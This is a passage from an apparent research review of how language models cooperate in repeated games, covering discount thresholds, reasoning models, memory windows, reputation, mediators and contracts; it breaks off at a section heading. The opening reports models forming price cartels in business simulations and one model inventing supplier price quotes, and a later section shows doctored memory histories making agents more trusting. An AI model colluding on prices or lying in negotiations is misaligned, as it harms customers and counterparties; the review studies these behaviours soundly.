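The vending machine games are closer to a real business, and they suggest that a long future is not enough to produce a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Anthropic models. Fable 5 then formed them in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5,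 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Opus 5.5's games still covered a year, so the length of the future cannot explain the change. Its opponents were different, which might have made cartels less attractive, but its thirty considered refusals suggest that the model itself changed. It did not become more honest in general, since it still invented price quotes when bargaining with suppliers. The three models in those games did not collude, and they finished with average balances of between $7,930 and $10,530, more than any of the three models in the July games.

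## Do models calculate from the horizon or recognise a familiar game?

A model that cooperates in a long game may have weighed the gain from defecting now against the loss in later rounds. Or the prompt may have resembled the many texts that recommend cooperation in repeated games, and the model gave the usual recommendation without using the numbers in the prompt. Both processes often lead to the same moves, so an experimenter has to change those numbers to tell them apart.

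With the usual payoffs, a model that calculates and cares only about its own points should defect whenever δ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, whether it cooperates depends on what it expects its partner to do. If new payoffs move the threshold to 0.2 or 0.8, the point where the model stops cooperating should move as well. Once the model learns that the current round is the last, it should defect.

A model that recognises a type of game should respond more to the prompt's wording than to its numbers. It would cooperate at any mention of further rounds, whether δ was 0.2 or 0.9, and changing the payoffs would have little effect. In an announced last round, it might keep cooperating because the prompt still describes a repeated game. But it might also defect because it has learned from the published literature that people defect in last rounds, so last-round defection is weaker evidence of calculation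 than it looks.

A model may also calculate and care about its partner. Suppose it values each of its partner's points at a fraction w of one of its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3w a round, mutual defection 1 + w, and exploiting the partner still 5. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ (5 − 3 − 3w)/(5 − 1 − w) = (2 − 3w)/(4 − w).

At w = 1/4 this is a third instead of a half, and at w = 2/3 it is zero. So nobody can predict exactly where a calculating model should switch. But unless w is large, the model should switch somewhere, and the switching point should move when the payoffs change.

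### Where the tested values lie

Few experiments have looked for a switch near the threshold. The table sorts the values of δ in seven experiments, including the 0.7 given in the prompts of *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026). For Keppo and colleagues, δ is the sellers' stated patience. *CoopEval* covered several games, and its figure of 0.5 is based on the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

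| Study | Threshold | δ below it | δ at it | δ above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 0.5 | 0.25 | none | 0.75, 0.9 |
| Pal and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 (one-shot control) | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.54 | 0, 0.5 | none | 0.75 |
| *CoopEval* | 0.5 | none | none | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* | 0.5 | none | none | 0.7 |
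| *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* | 0.5 | none | none | 0.8 |
| Keppo and colleagues | 0.26 | 0 | none | 0.95 |

A flat response to δ above the threshold is consistent with the theory. The insensitivity to δ in *CoopEval*, like most of the flat rows in Pal and colleagues' results, is therefore compatible with calculation, but it is equally compatible with habit. Another result from *CoopEval* is harder to explain as calculation. The reputation mechanism increased cooperation more when δ was lower, even though a good reputation should be worth less when future interaction is less likely.

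Payne and Alloui-Cros tested a value well below the threshold, but only on two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, but GPT-4o mini did not.

Zheng and colleagues' values are less well placed than they look, because both 0 and 0.5 lie below the threshold. A self-interested agent that calculated from the horizon would defect at both and could start cooperating only at 0.75. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 instead cooperated most at 0.5. The samples are small, but the pattern looks more like a reaction to any mention of further rounds than like calculation.

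*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates a separate threshold for each of five games and sets δ above it. It also includes a control with a known horizon of the same expected length, as Dal Bó had done with his students. This design can show whether an uncertain end matters when expected length is held constant, but not whether a model responds to the threshold, because no tested value of δ is below it.

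Pal and colleagues came close to a test that could separate the two accounts. In their second set of games, the threshold was x/10, where x was the payoff from mutual defection. They varied x without stating δ, and varied δ only with the usual payoffs. The test would need to vary both together. At x = 2 and δ = 0.3, cooperation can be in a player's interest because δ is above the threshold of 0.2. At x = 8 and δ = 0.7, it can't be, because δ is below the threshold of 0.8. A self-interested model that calculates would cooperate only in the first game, while a model that reacts to how likely another round sounds would cooperate more in the second.

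### A public goods game with an announced end

Po Han Teo, an independent researcher, tested both a stated δ and an announced last round in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Agents running on Qwen 2.5 open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each member. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If one gave nothing while the other three gave everything, the free-rider ended with 44. If nobody gave anything, each kept 20. The threshold for δ is therefore (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5.

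One prompt described a game of ten rounds, and another described an indefinite game with a δ of 0.8, which lasts five rounds on average. Only the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave more tokens under the second prompt, by 1.8 to 3.3. Expected length can't explain the increase, because the indefinite game was shorter on average.

When Teo added a sentence announcing the final round, the larger model kept giving its usual amount at every randomness setting but one, an exception Teo treats as noise. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game, fixed or indefinite, and retrieves a matching level of generosity without working out where in the game it is.

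The last round requires no backward induction, although Teo presents the result as a failure to use it. With no later round to protect, each token given away loses the giver 0.6 whatever the others do. Either the model didn't make this one-step calculation or it gave for the others' sake. The test also had two weaknesses. The agents had to answer with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first. And the example prompt Teo prints lists only two past rounds before announcing the last round of a ten-round game, which may have made the announcement hard to use.

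When Teo's prompt stated what the others would give on average, the larger model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, similar to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally. But over ten rounds, people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the Qwen models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

Current frontier models behave differently from these and from one another. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Celso de Melo and colleagues had them play 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against programmed partners. In the last round against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, as GPT-5 had at the end of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3 always did if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, Gemini 3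 cooperated more when the picture of the partner's face shown after each round had a cooperative expression. Reputation and facial expression can't change which move earns more in the last round, so Gemini 3 was not just maximising its own points.

### Whether first defections move earlier

The people in Embrey and colleagues' experiment defected earlier with practice in games with a known horizon. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for the same learning in five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, three of which were reasoning models. Five copies of a model formed a group, and every pair played ten rounds with the usual payoffs. Then the whole group started again. The prompt stated the number of rounds and included an anonymous record of all the earlier games. Agents learning backward induction should have made their first defection a little earlier each time.

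People tend to cooperate for a while and then defect for good. Jung and colleagues found that the agents often switched back and forth instead, or defected early and apparently at random, so the round of the first defection was a poor guide to how cooperation broke down.

Some of the defections came from a calculation that ignored the future. In one written trace, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate. Cooperating would then earn 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting always earns more under this calculation, so the model defected. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but it treats p as fixed, as if defecting now could not affect the partner's later choices. A model that reasons like this neither weighs the future nor recalls that repeated games call for cooperation, so it fits neither account.

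Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not produce the highest total. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous programmed partners than with extortionate ones over 30 rounds. The reminder widened that gap to 80 points. The reminder also delayed the first defection in the ten-round group games. It had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model.

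Jung and colleagues infer that Qwen3-8B could already reciprocate but was looking only one round ahead. Even with the reminder, its cooperation with extortionate partners still collapsed quickly. This is evidence against a sceptic's possible objection that the reminder simply hinted at a famous lesson about this game, because a model responding only to a cue to cooperate would have had no reason to treat those partners differently.

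### A horizon that nobody stated

Conclusions about the horizon depend on what the prompt contained, and researchers can get this wrong about their own experiments. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected a paper they had released earlier that year, in which seven models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and other games. The first version described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with a maximum the players knew, and compared the models' play with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. In fact every game ran for 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the current round number. Constant defection was the wrong standard because nobody had told the models when the game would end or how likely it was to continue. The sustained cooperation that had looked like a departure from theory could therefore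 have been an equilibrium.

The audit found a second fault that matters for any claim about reasoning models. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded the empty answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. The first version had described Kimi K2 as timing its defections strategically. Cooperation across all the models declined to 76% in the faulty records, but among genuine answers it stayed between 89% and 95% through to the fifteenth round.

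### Reasoning models where defection pays

The idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative comes mainly from two 2025 studies. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) began with a one-shot public goods game for four players. Each player either kept 100 points or contributed them to a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made it write out five or six steps of reasoning before choosing, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

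They then compared models from four companies with reasoning counterparts from the same companies. The table gives the number of cooperative choices out of 100 in two one-shot games.

| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
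| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Every row shows a drop, but the size varies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by a few points, and DeepSeek-V3 was already near zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The empty answers that spoiled Kimi K2's record don't seem to be the cause here, since o1 also gave away an average of 42 out of 100 points when it could simply divide them with a partner.

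The prompts did not tell the models to earn as much as possible, but in one trial that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o's own list of reasoning steps ended with ensuring its self-interest. The extra steps may therefore have given the model a goal as well as a way to calculate its best move. In a one-shot game, defection is the best choice for a player with that goal, so these results can't show that reasoning reduces cooperation when cooperating would earn the player more.

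Li and Shirado's ten-round game is more relevant to that. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every mix and ran each mix 100 times. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time throughout. In evenly mixed groups, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%, and overall cooperation settled below 50%. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

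By the usual formula, the threshold for δ in this game is one third. A player gets 200 if everyone contributes, 250 as a lone free-rider and 100 if nobody contributes, and (250 − 200)/(250 − 100) = 1/3. So cooperation could have been worthwhile if the game was likely enough to continue. But the models weren't told δ or the number of rounds. The first prompt described future interaction as uncertain, and they learned only afterwards that they would play again. o1 may have treated each round as possibly the last.

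In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer game in which agents could enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. In one of the groups, members could also pay to reward or punish one another. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could track another from round to round. The table gives the average contribution and the share of contributions that were five tokens or fewer, which the researchers count as free-riding.

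| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment on which this one was based contributed 18.3 on average. Every reasoning model contributed less than all the non-reasoning models, which fits the paper's title. But o3-mini, which was tested at three levels of reasoning effort, contributed more as the effort increased. Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort, so the trend is tentative. Still, the o3-mini comparison comes closest in the experiment to changing only the amount of reasoning.

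### The same kind of model where cooperation pays

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, dispute the conclusion that reasoning in itself weakens cooperation. In their donation game, two agents meet once, and the donor can give up a payoff c to give the other a larger payoff b. The donor then becomes a recipient with a new partner in the next round. If future donors will know what it did and refuse to help a defector, donating loses c now and gains b one round later. Donating is therefore worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round's payoff and plays the same role as δ.

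Zhu and colleagues compared games with and without gossip, which let recipients send everyone a message about the donor. Without gossip, a defector's next partner knows nothing about the defection, so donors never gain from donating. The table shows the cooperation rates, in per cent, when the game had no fixed end and γ was 0.99.

| Model | Group | No gossip | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36 | 99 |
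| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0 | 69 |

The reasoning models usually donated when doing so could benefit them, and never when it could not. When the number of rounds was fixed and known, they mostly defected even with gossip, while some of the chat models cooperated at high rates. Zhu and colleagues also set γ to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and cooperation generally rose with it, especially in the reasoning models. *CoopEval* and most of Pal and colleagues' tests did not find this response to the future.

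The table is stronger evidence that reasoning models follow incentives than that reasoning causes them to. With gossip, the chat models cooperated about as often on average as the reasoning models, 87% against 85%. Two of the four chat models also never donated without gossip. In the best-controlled comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on and off, the rates barely differ.

De Melo and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a replication with recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, Gemini 3 in 52% and GPT-5.2 in 54%. Among the older models without built-in reasoning, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 57% and GPT-4o in 43%, so there was no general decline. The newer models' cooperation varied strongly with the partner. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners, up from 74% for the older group, and in 18% with extortionate ones. De Melo and colleagues point out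 that the two generations also differ in size, data and safety training. The newer models also had to explain every choice, while the older ones did not in their main runs.

On balance, the 2026 results count against a general loss of cooperation. They leave a narrower version of the 2025 finding, that early reasoning models defected readily in one-shot games, in games of unstated length, and in groups whose members could not recognise one another. The exceptions are o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in Zheng and colleagues' study, which kept defecting at a stated δ of 0.75, where cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

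### What a written reason is worth

Much of the case for calculation rests on what models write, and de Melo and colleagues warn that an explanation may be a justification made up after the choice. This objection applies to the analysis by Piedrahita and colleagues, who had GPT-4o sort agents' stated reasons into categories. Agents whose cooperation grew over time offered cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents that increasingly defected. The defectors appealed to Nash equilibrium 32 points more often and to free-riding 28 points more often. But a model that has just given its tokens away and must say why will naturally mention the good of the group, so the reasons would match the behaviour even if they had no influence on it.

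A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. Li and Shirado forced GPT-4o to write more reasoning steps, and its cooperation dropped sharply, which shows that the writing affected its choices. Fish and colleagues inserted sentences about price wars into their agents' plans, but the effect was much smaller. *The Memory Curse* (2026) removed the written reasoning altogether, which made cooperation under long memory windows far less stable from run to run.

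A stated reason is also more credible when it cites a number and the choice changes as the experimenter varies that number. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models referred explicitly to γ when weighing whether donating was worthwhile, and they donated more as γ rose. GPT-4o mini's remark about fostering trust, made in a match with a 75% chance of ending at once, does not meet this test.

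### A game the models have read about

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the most discussed games in social science, usually with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* uses a prompt that gives those payoffs, calls the game repeated and names the two actions Cooperate and Defect. A model trained on the literature could answer without using the δ of 0.7. Li and Shirado did not mention the repetition in their ten-round game, partly because a model may have learned in training that cooperation is best when a public goods game is repeated. But hiding the horizon also meant that they couldn't measure its effect.

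Disguising the game does not reliably help. De Melo and colleagues presented it as a choice between a green and a blue project, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. All three of the newer models still mentioned tit-for-tat in their explanations. (The threshold for these payoffs is (7 − 5)/(7 − 3) = 0.5, so even a model that had memorised that figure would have been right.)

Recognition can also be partial. In one of Teo's games, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. People guess about 37 on average, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 44.44 in essentially every trial, whatever the randomness setting. That is 100 × (2/3)², the value the standard derivation reaches after two steps on its way to zero. Such a constant answer looks more like part of a remembered solution than a fresh calculation, though the model may have worked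 it out each time.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that describing a game differently can change how one model plays without changing how another does. In a bluffing game, GPT-4o mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant rounds when the prompt told a story about claims and challenges, and in 65% to 67% when it described the same incentives in formal or minimal terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 58% to 59% under all three descriptions. The descriptions were not perfectly equivalent, since only the story used the word "bluff" and the other two displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently. Even so, a familiarity effect measured in one model is weak evidence about other models.

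De Melo and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the familiar story and changing the payoffs to those of a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the partner does. A model that chooses by the payoffs should always cooperate. The older models did so only about 60% of the time, and GPT-4o explained one defection as the safer choice against a competitive partner, reasoning that fits a Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round, so they were responding to the payoffs and not just the story. But a player can find the best move in a harmony game by looking at a single round, so the test doesn't show whether these models would also respond to a change in the threshold.

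## What memory and changing partners do to cooperation

An expected future can deter defection only if someone will know about the defection later and respond to it. The condition for sellers who may miss a price cut applies here too. If later partners learn of a defection with probability ρ and then defect forever, cooperation is worthwhile under the usual payoffs when

δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

If later partners always find out about a defection, the threshold for δ is 0.5, as before. It rises to about 0.91 if they find out one time in ten, and no δ below 1 is high enough if they never do. The calculation is the same whether the later partner is the victim or a stranger who has heard about the defection, so in theory a record of conduct can replace a fixed partner.

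In experiments, agents that saw more of the past often cooperated less, even though an agent can ignore all but the latest round.

### Retaliation without end

An early example of the problem appears in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), where Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. GPT-4 had access to the number of rounds and the full history. When one partner, a program, defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it after the first round. GPT-4 still tended not to resume cooperating when the researchers relabelled the options, changed the cover story or lengthened the game.

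GPT-4 scored 90 points by continuing to defect against this partner, compared with the 72 it would have scored by cooperating from round two. But it does not seem to have been maximising its points, because it cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, scoring 80 points when constant defection would have scored 100. Grim trigger fits both results better than maximising points does. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection if they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

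Grim trigger does badly in a long game if players make mistakes. If two players using it each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average, and the chance of no accident in 500 rounds is about one in 23,000. Forgetting could help, because the players would stop reacting to an old accident. But if both answer defection with defection, even a short memory keeps filling with new defections, so one of them also has to risk cooperating again.

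### Memory windows from 0 to 80 rounds

*The Memory Curse* kept δ at 0.99 and varied how much of the past the agents saw. It tested seven openly available models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Two or three copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a memory window of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The prompt told agents the value of δ and that the other players would see each choice. It asked them to aim for the highest long-run total and to reason briefly in writing before choosing. Each combination of model, game and window had three runs.

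δ was far above the cooperation threshold in all four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0. In a public goods game, three players each kept or contributed one point. The contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among all three.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower claim, plus 2 points for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

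In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, and a trustee decides whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. A trustee who keeps the returns earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

The table averages the seven models' cooperation rates, in per cent.

| Game | No memory | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
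| Prisoner's Dilemma | 43 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 87 |
| Public goods | 14 | 73 | 78 | 63 | 51 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 31 | 63 | 74 | 59 | 39 |
| Trust Game | 4 | 51 | 58 | 40 | 23 |

Seeing a single past round made a very large difference, although δ was the same in every prompt. This is good evidence that a long future does little for agents that cannot see how their partners behaved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect seems to have depended on written reasoning. Models that answered without it cooperated 97% of the time, even with no memory. So the models were inclined to cooperate in this game, but often defected when they reasoned about a partner whose past moves they couldn't see.

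Extending memory beyond two rounds usually lowered cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with a window of two rounds, 36% with five and 21% with 80. The researchers classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as showing a "memory curse" and the other ten as immune. The classification is somewhat loose, since the 18 include Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell only from 38% to 35% between windows of two and 80 rounds. But the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 16 of the 18.

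Neither a model's size nor its general ability predicts which cases were immune. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma at every window above zero, but its cooperation rate in the Trust Game fell from 93% to 7%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated about 98% of the time in the Trust Game with both two and 80 rounds, but its rate in the Traveler's Dilemma fell from 89% to 8%.

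Scores also fell sharply. Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 8.6 points a round in the Trust Game with a two-round window and 5.2 with an 80-round window, not much above the 4 points from mutual defection. Both agents had largely settled into constant defection, which is an equilibrium at every δ.

### Long records and bad records

A longer record takes up more of the prompt and contains more old defections. To separate these two effects, the researchers gave agents in the Trust Game a doctored history. It was always 80 rounds long, and all but the most recent rounds showed mutual cooperation that had never happened. The table compares cooperation rates, in per cent, under real and doctored histories.

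| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 10 | 84 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 36 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 7 | 97 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 2 | 88 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 45 | 29 |

The length of the history cannot be the cause, because the doctored histories were as long as the real ones. All five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with the two real rounds alone, though forty real rounds undid most of the gain. A long memory therefore supports cooperation when it is full of cooperative rounds, so anyone who can write to an agent's memory can make the agent more trusting.

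The researchers suspected that agents with a long history of defection stop thinking about the future. They counted words in about 378,000 written reasons. As GPT-OSS-20B's window grew from two rounds to 80, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became 57% less frequent, and defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" also became slightly less frequent. In its written reasons, then, the model mostly stopped discussing mutual benefit and did not grow more suspicious. This change could be a result of the breakdown in cooperation, since there is little mutual benefit to discuss after hundreds of rounds of mutual defection.

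Changing the reasoning gives a better test. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 written reasons, all from public goods games and chosen because they discussed the future. With an 80-round window, its cooperation then rose from 50% to almost 100% in public goods, from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game. The cooperative move in the Traveler's Dilemma had a different label from the one in the training examples, so the model had not simply learned to repeat a label.

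The trained model may still have learned to cooperate more than to think ahead. The researchers did not select examples by the move that followed, but 98% of reasons in this style were followed by cooperation. The model also played only against copies of itself, so it is unclear whether it would still punish a partner who exploited it, or defect if the game were likely to end soon.

Removing written reasoning also often raised cooperation. With an 80-round window, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game when it answered directly, but in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. Across all 28 combinations, cooperation averaged 60% without reasoning and 50% with it. But Gemma 3 12B contributed to the public good 53% of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't. Written reasoning seems to make some models give more weight to old defections, but it can also lead a model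 that otherwise acts selfishly to cooperate.

In other games, the researchers mixed agents with long and short memories. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw two past rounds played the public goods game with two copies that saw 80, it contributed 38% of the time and they contributed 5% of the time. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral-7B and one point for Llama 4 Scout. In the Trust Game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested. But that agent was always player 1, and the two players' payoffs differ, so its role may explain part of the gap.

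### Fixed partners and strangers with records

*CoopEval* compares a fixed partner with other arrangements that could sustain cooperation. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents play the same four dilemmas, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and every model plays every other. In the repeated versions, δ is 0.8 and agents see the last three rounds.

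In two of the arrangements, agents changed partners after every round. In one of these, each agent saw what its new partner had done in recent rounds. In the other, it also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done in their own games, and so on. In the remaining two arrangements, agents played only once but could appoint a mediator or sign a contract.

In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a selection test.

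| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fixed partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
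| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The Trust Game scores overstate how cooperative the agents are. If the investor hands over the money and the trustee keeps it, their payoffs of 0 and 20 average 10, the same as if both had cooperated. A score of 0.89 therefore measures only how often investors trusted their partners, whether or not the trustees kept the money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, by contrast, the score equals the cooperation rate.

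Cooperation was much higher with a fixed partner than in the one-shot game, where only GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity. Records of past play raised it much less, even though the incentives were strong enough to support cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point, but at a δ of 0.8 the defector then loses about 1.95 points (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) over three rounds of punishment.

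In the first round with changing partners, when no agent had a record yet, models other than Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Agents then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Retaliation between fixed partners affects only that pair, but when partners change, an agent takes its bad record to the next game, and the agent that punishes it by defecting gets a bad record too.

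The fuller record lowered the score in all four games, even though it should have solved this problem. With it, an agent could count a defection against its partner only if the partner's victim had been in good standing, so punishing a defector would not damage the punisher's reputation. The most likely explanation is that the models could not make good use of so much information about who had done what to whom, though *CoopEval* did not test whether a clear summary would have helped.

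### Selection, and different values of δ

The selection test simulates users gradually switching to whichever model earns the most. The population starts with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average against the current mix and shrinks if it earns less. The payoffs come from games the models had already played, so the models don't learn during the test and only their shares change.

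With a fixed partner, selection raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99. Models that cooperated well with one another earned the most and displaced the rest. In the one-shot games, the same process lowered the score from 0.07 to 0.02, because the few agents that still cooperated lost out to defectors. Competition between models can therefore support cooperation when the same partners meet repeatedly.

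That result depends on which instructions users can choose. Every model here had the same instruction to maximise its own points. But in Willis and colleagues' simulation, users could also choose selfish instructions, which came to dominate in larger groups.

With a fixed partner, changing δ made no clear difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score was 0.86 at a δ of 0.7, 0.77 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.9, all of them above the threshold. Memory windows of two, three and four rounds gave scores of 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85. This does not conflict with *The Memory Curse*, where most of the damage to cooperation came with longer windows.

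With changing partners and the simpler record, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.41 and then 0.32 as δ rose. The scoring method may explain this puzzling decline. *CoopEval* ran every game for 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance that a real game would have reached it. The first three rounds therefore make up about 66% of the score when δ is 0.7 but only 34% when it is 0.9. If cooperation declines during a game, as the agents' retaliation suggests it did, a lower δ produces a higher score even when the agents behave identically.

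### Mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, a mediator is a published rule that chooses a move for every agent that delegates its decision. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent earns 2 points by delegating and 1 by defecting independently. If its partner defects independently, the agent earns 1 point whether it delegates or defects, because the mediator would also defect.

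A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whatever the partner does.

Both arrangements let agents cooperate without any shadow of the future, because they rely on enforcement rather than later rounds. *CoopEval* assumes that the mediator always follows its rule, that agents always pay what they owe, and that enforcement costs nothing.

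The agents had to design these rules themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and the proposal with the most approval won. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it. One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents usually recognised it and voted for it. Under mediation, though, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate when delegating was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

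Contracts could also leave an agent worse off than having no agreement. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point everyone gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages varied a great deal between repetitions, but they show that an agent can agree to payments that cost it more than it gains from cooperation.

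### When a record can replace a fixed partner

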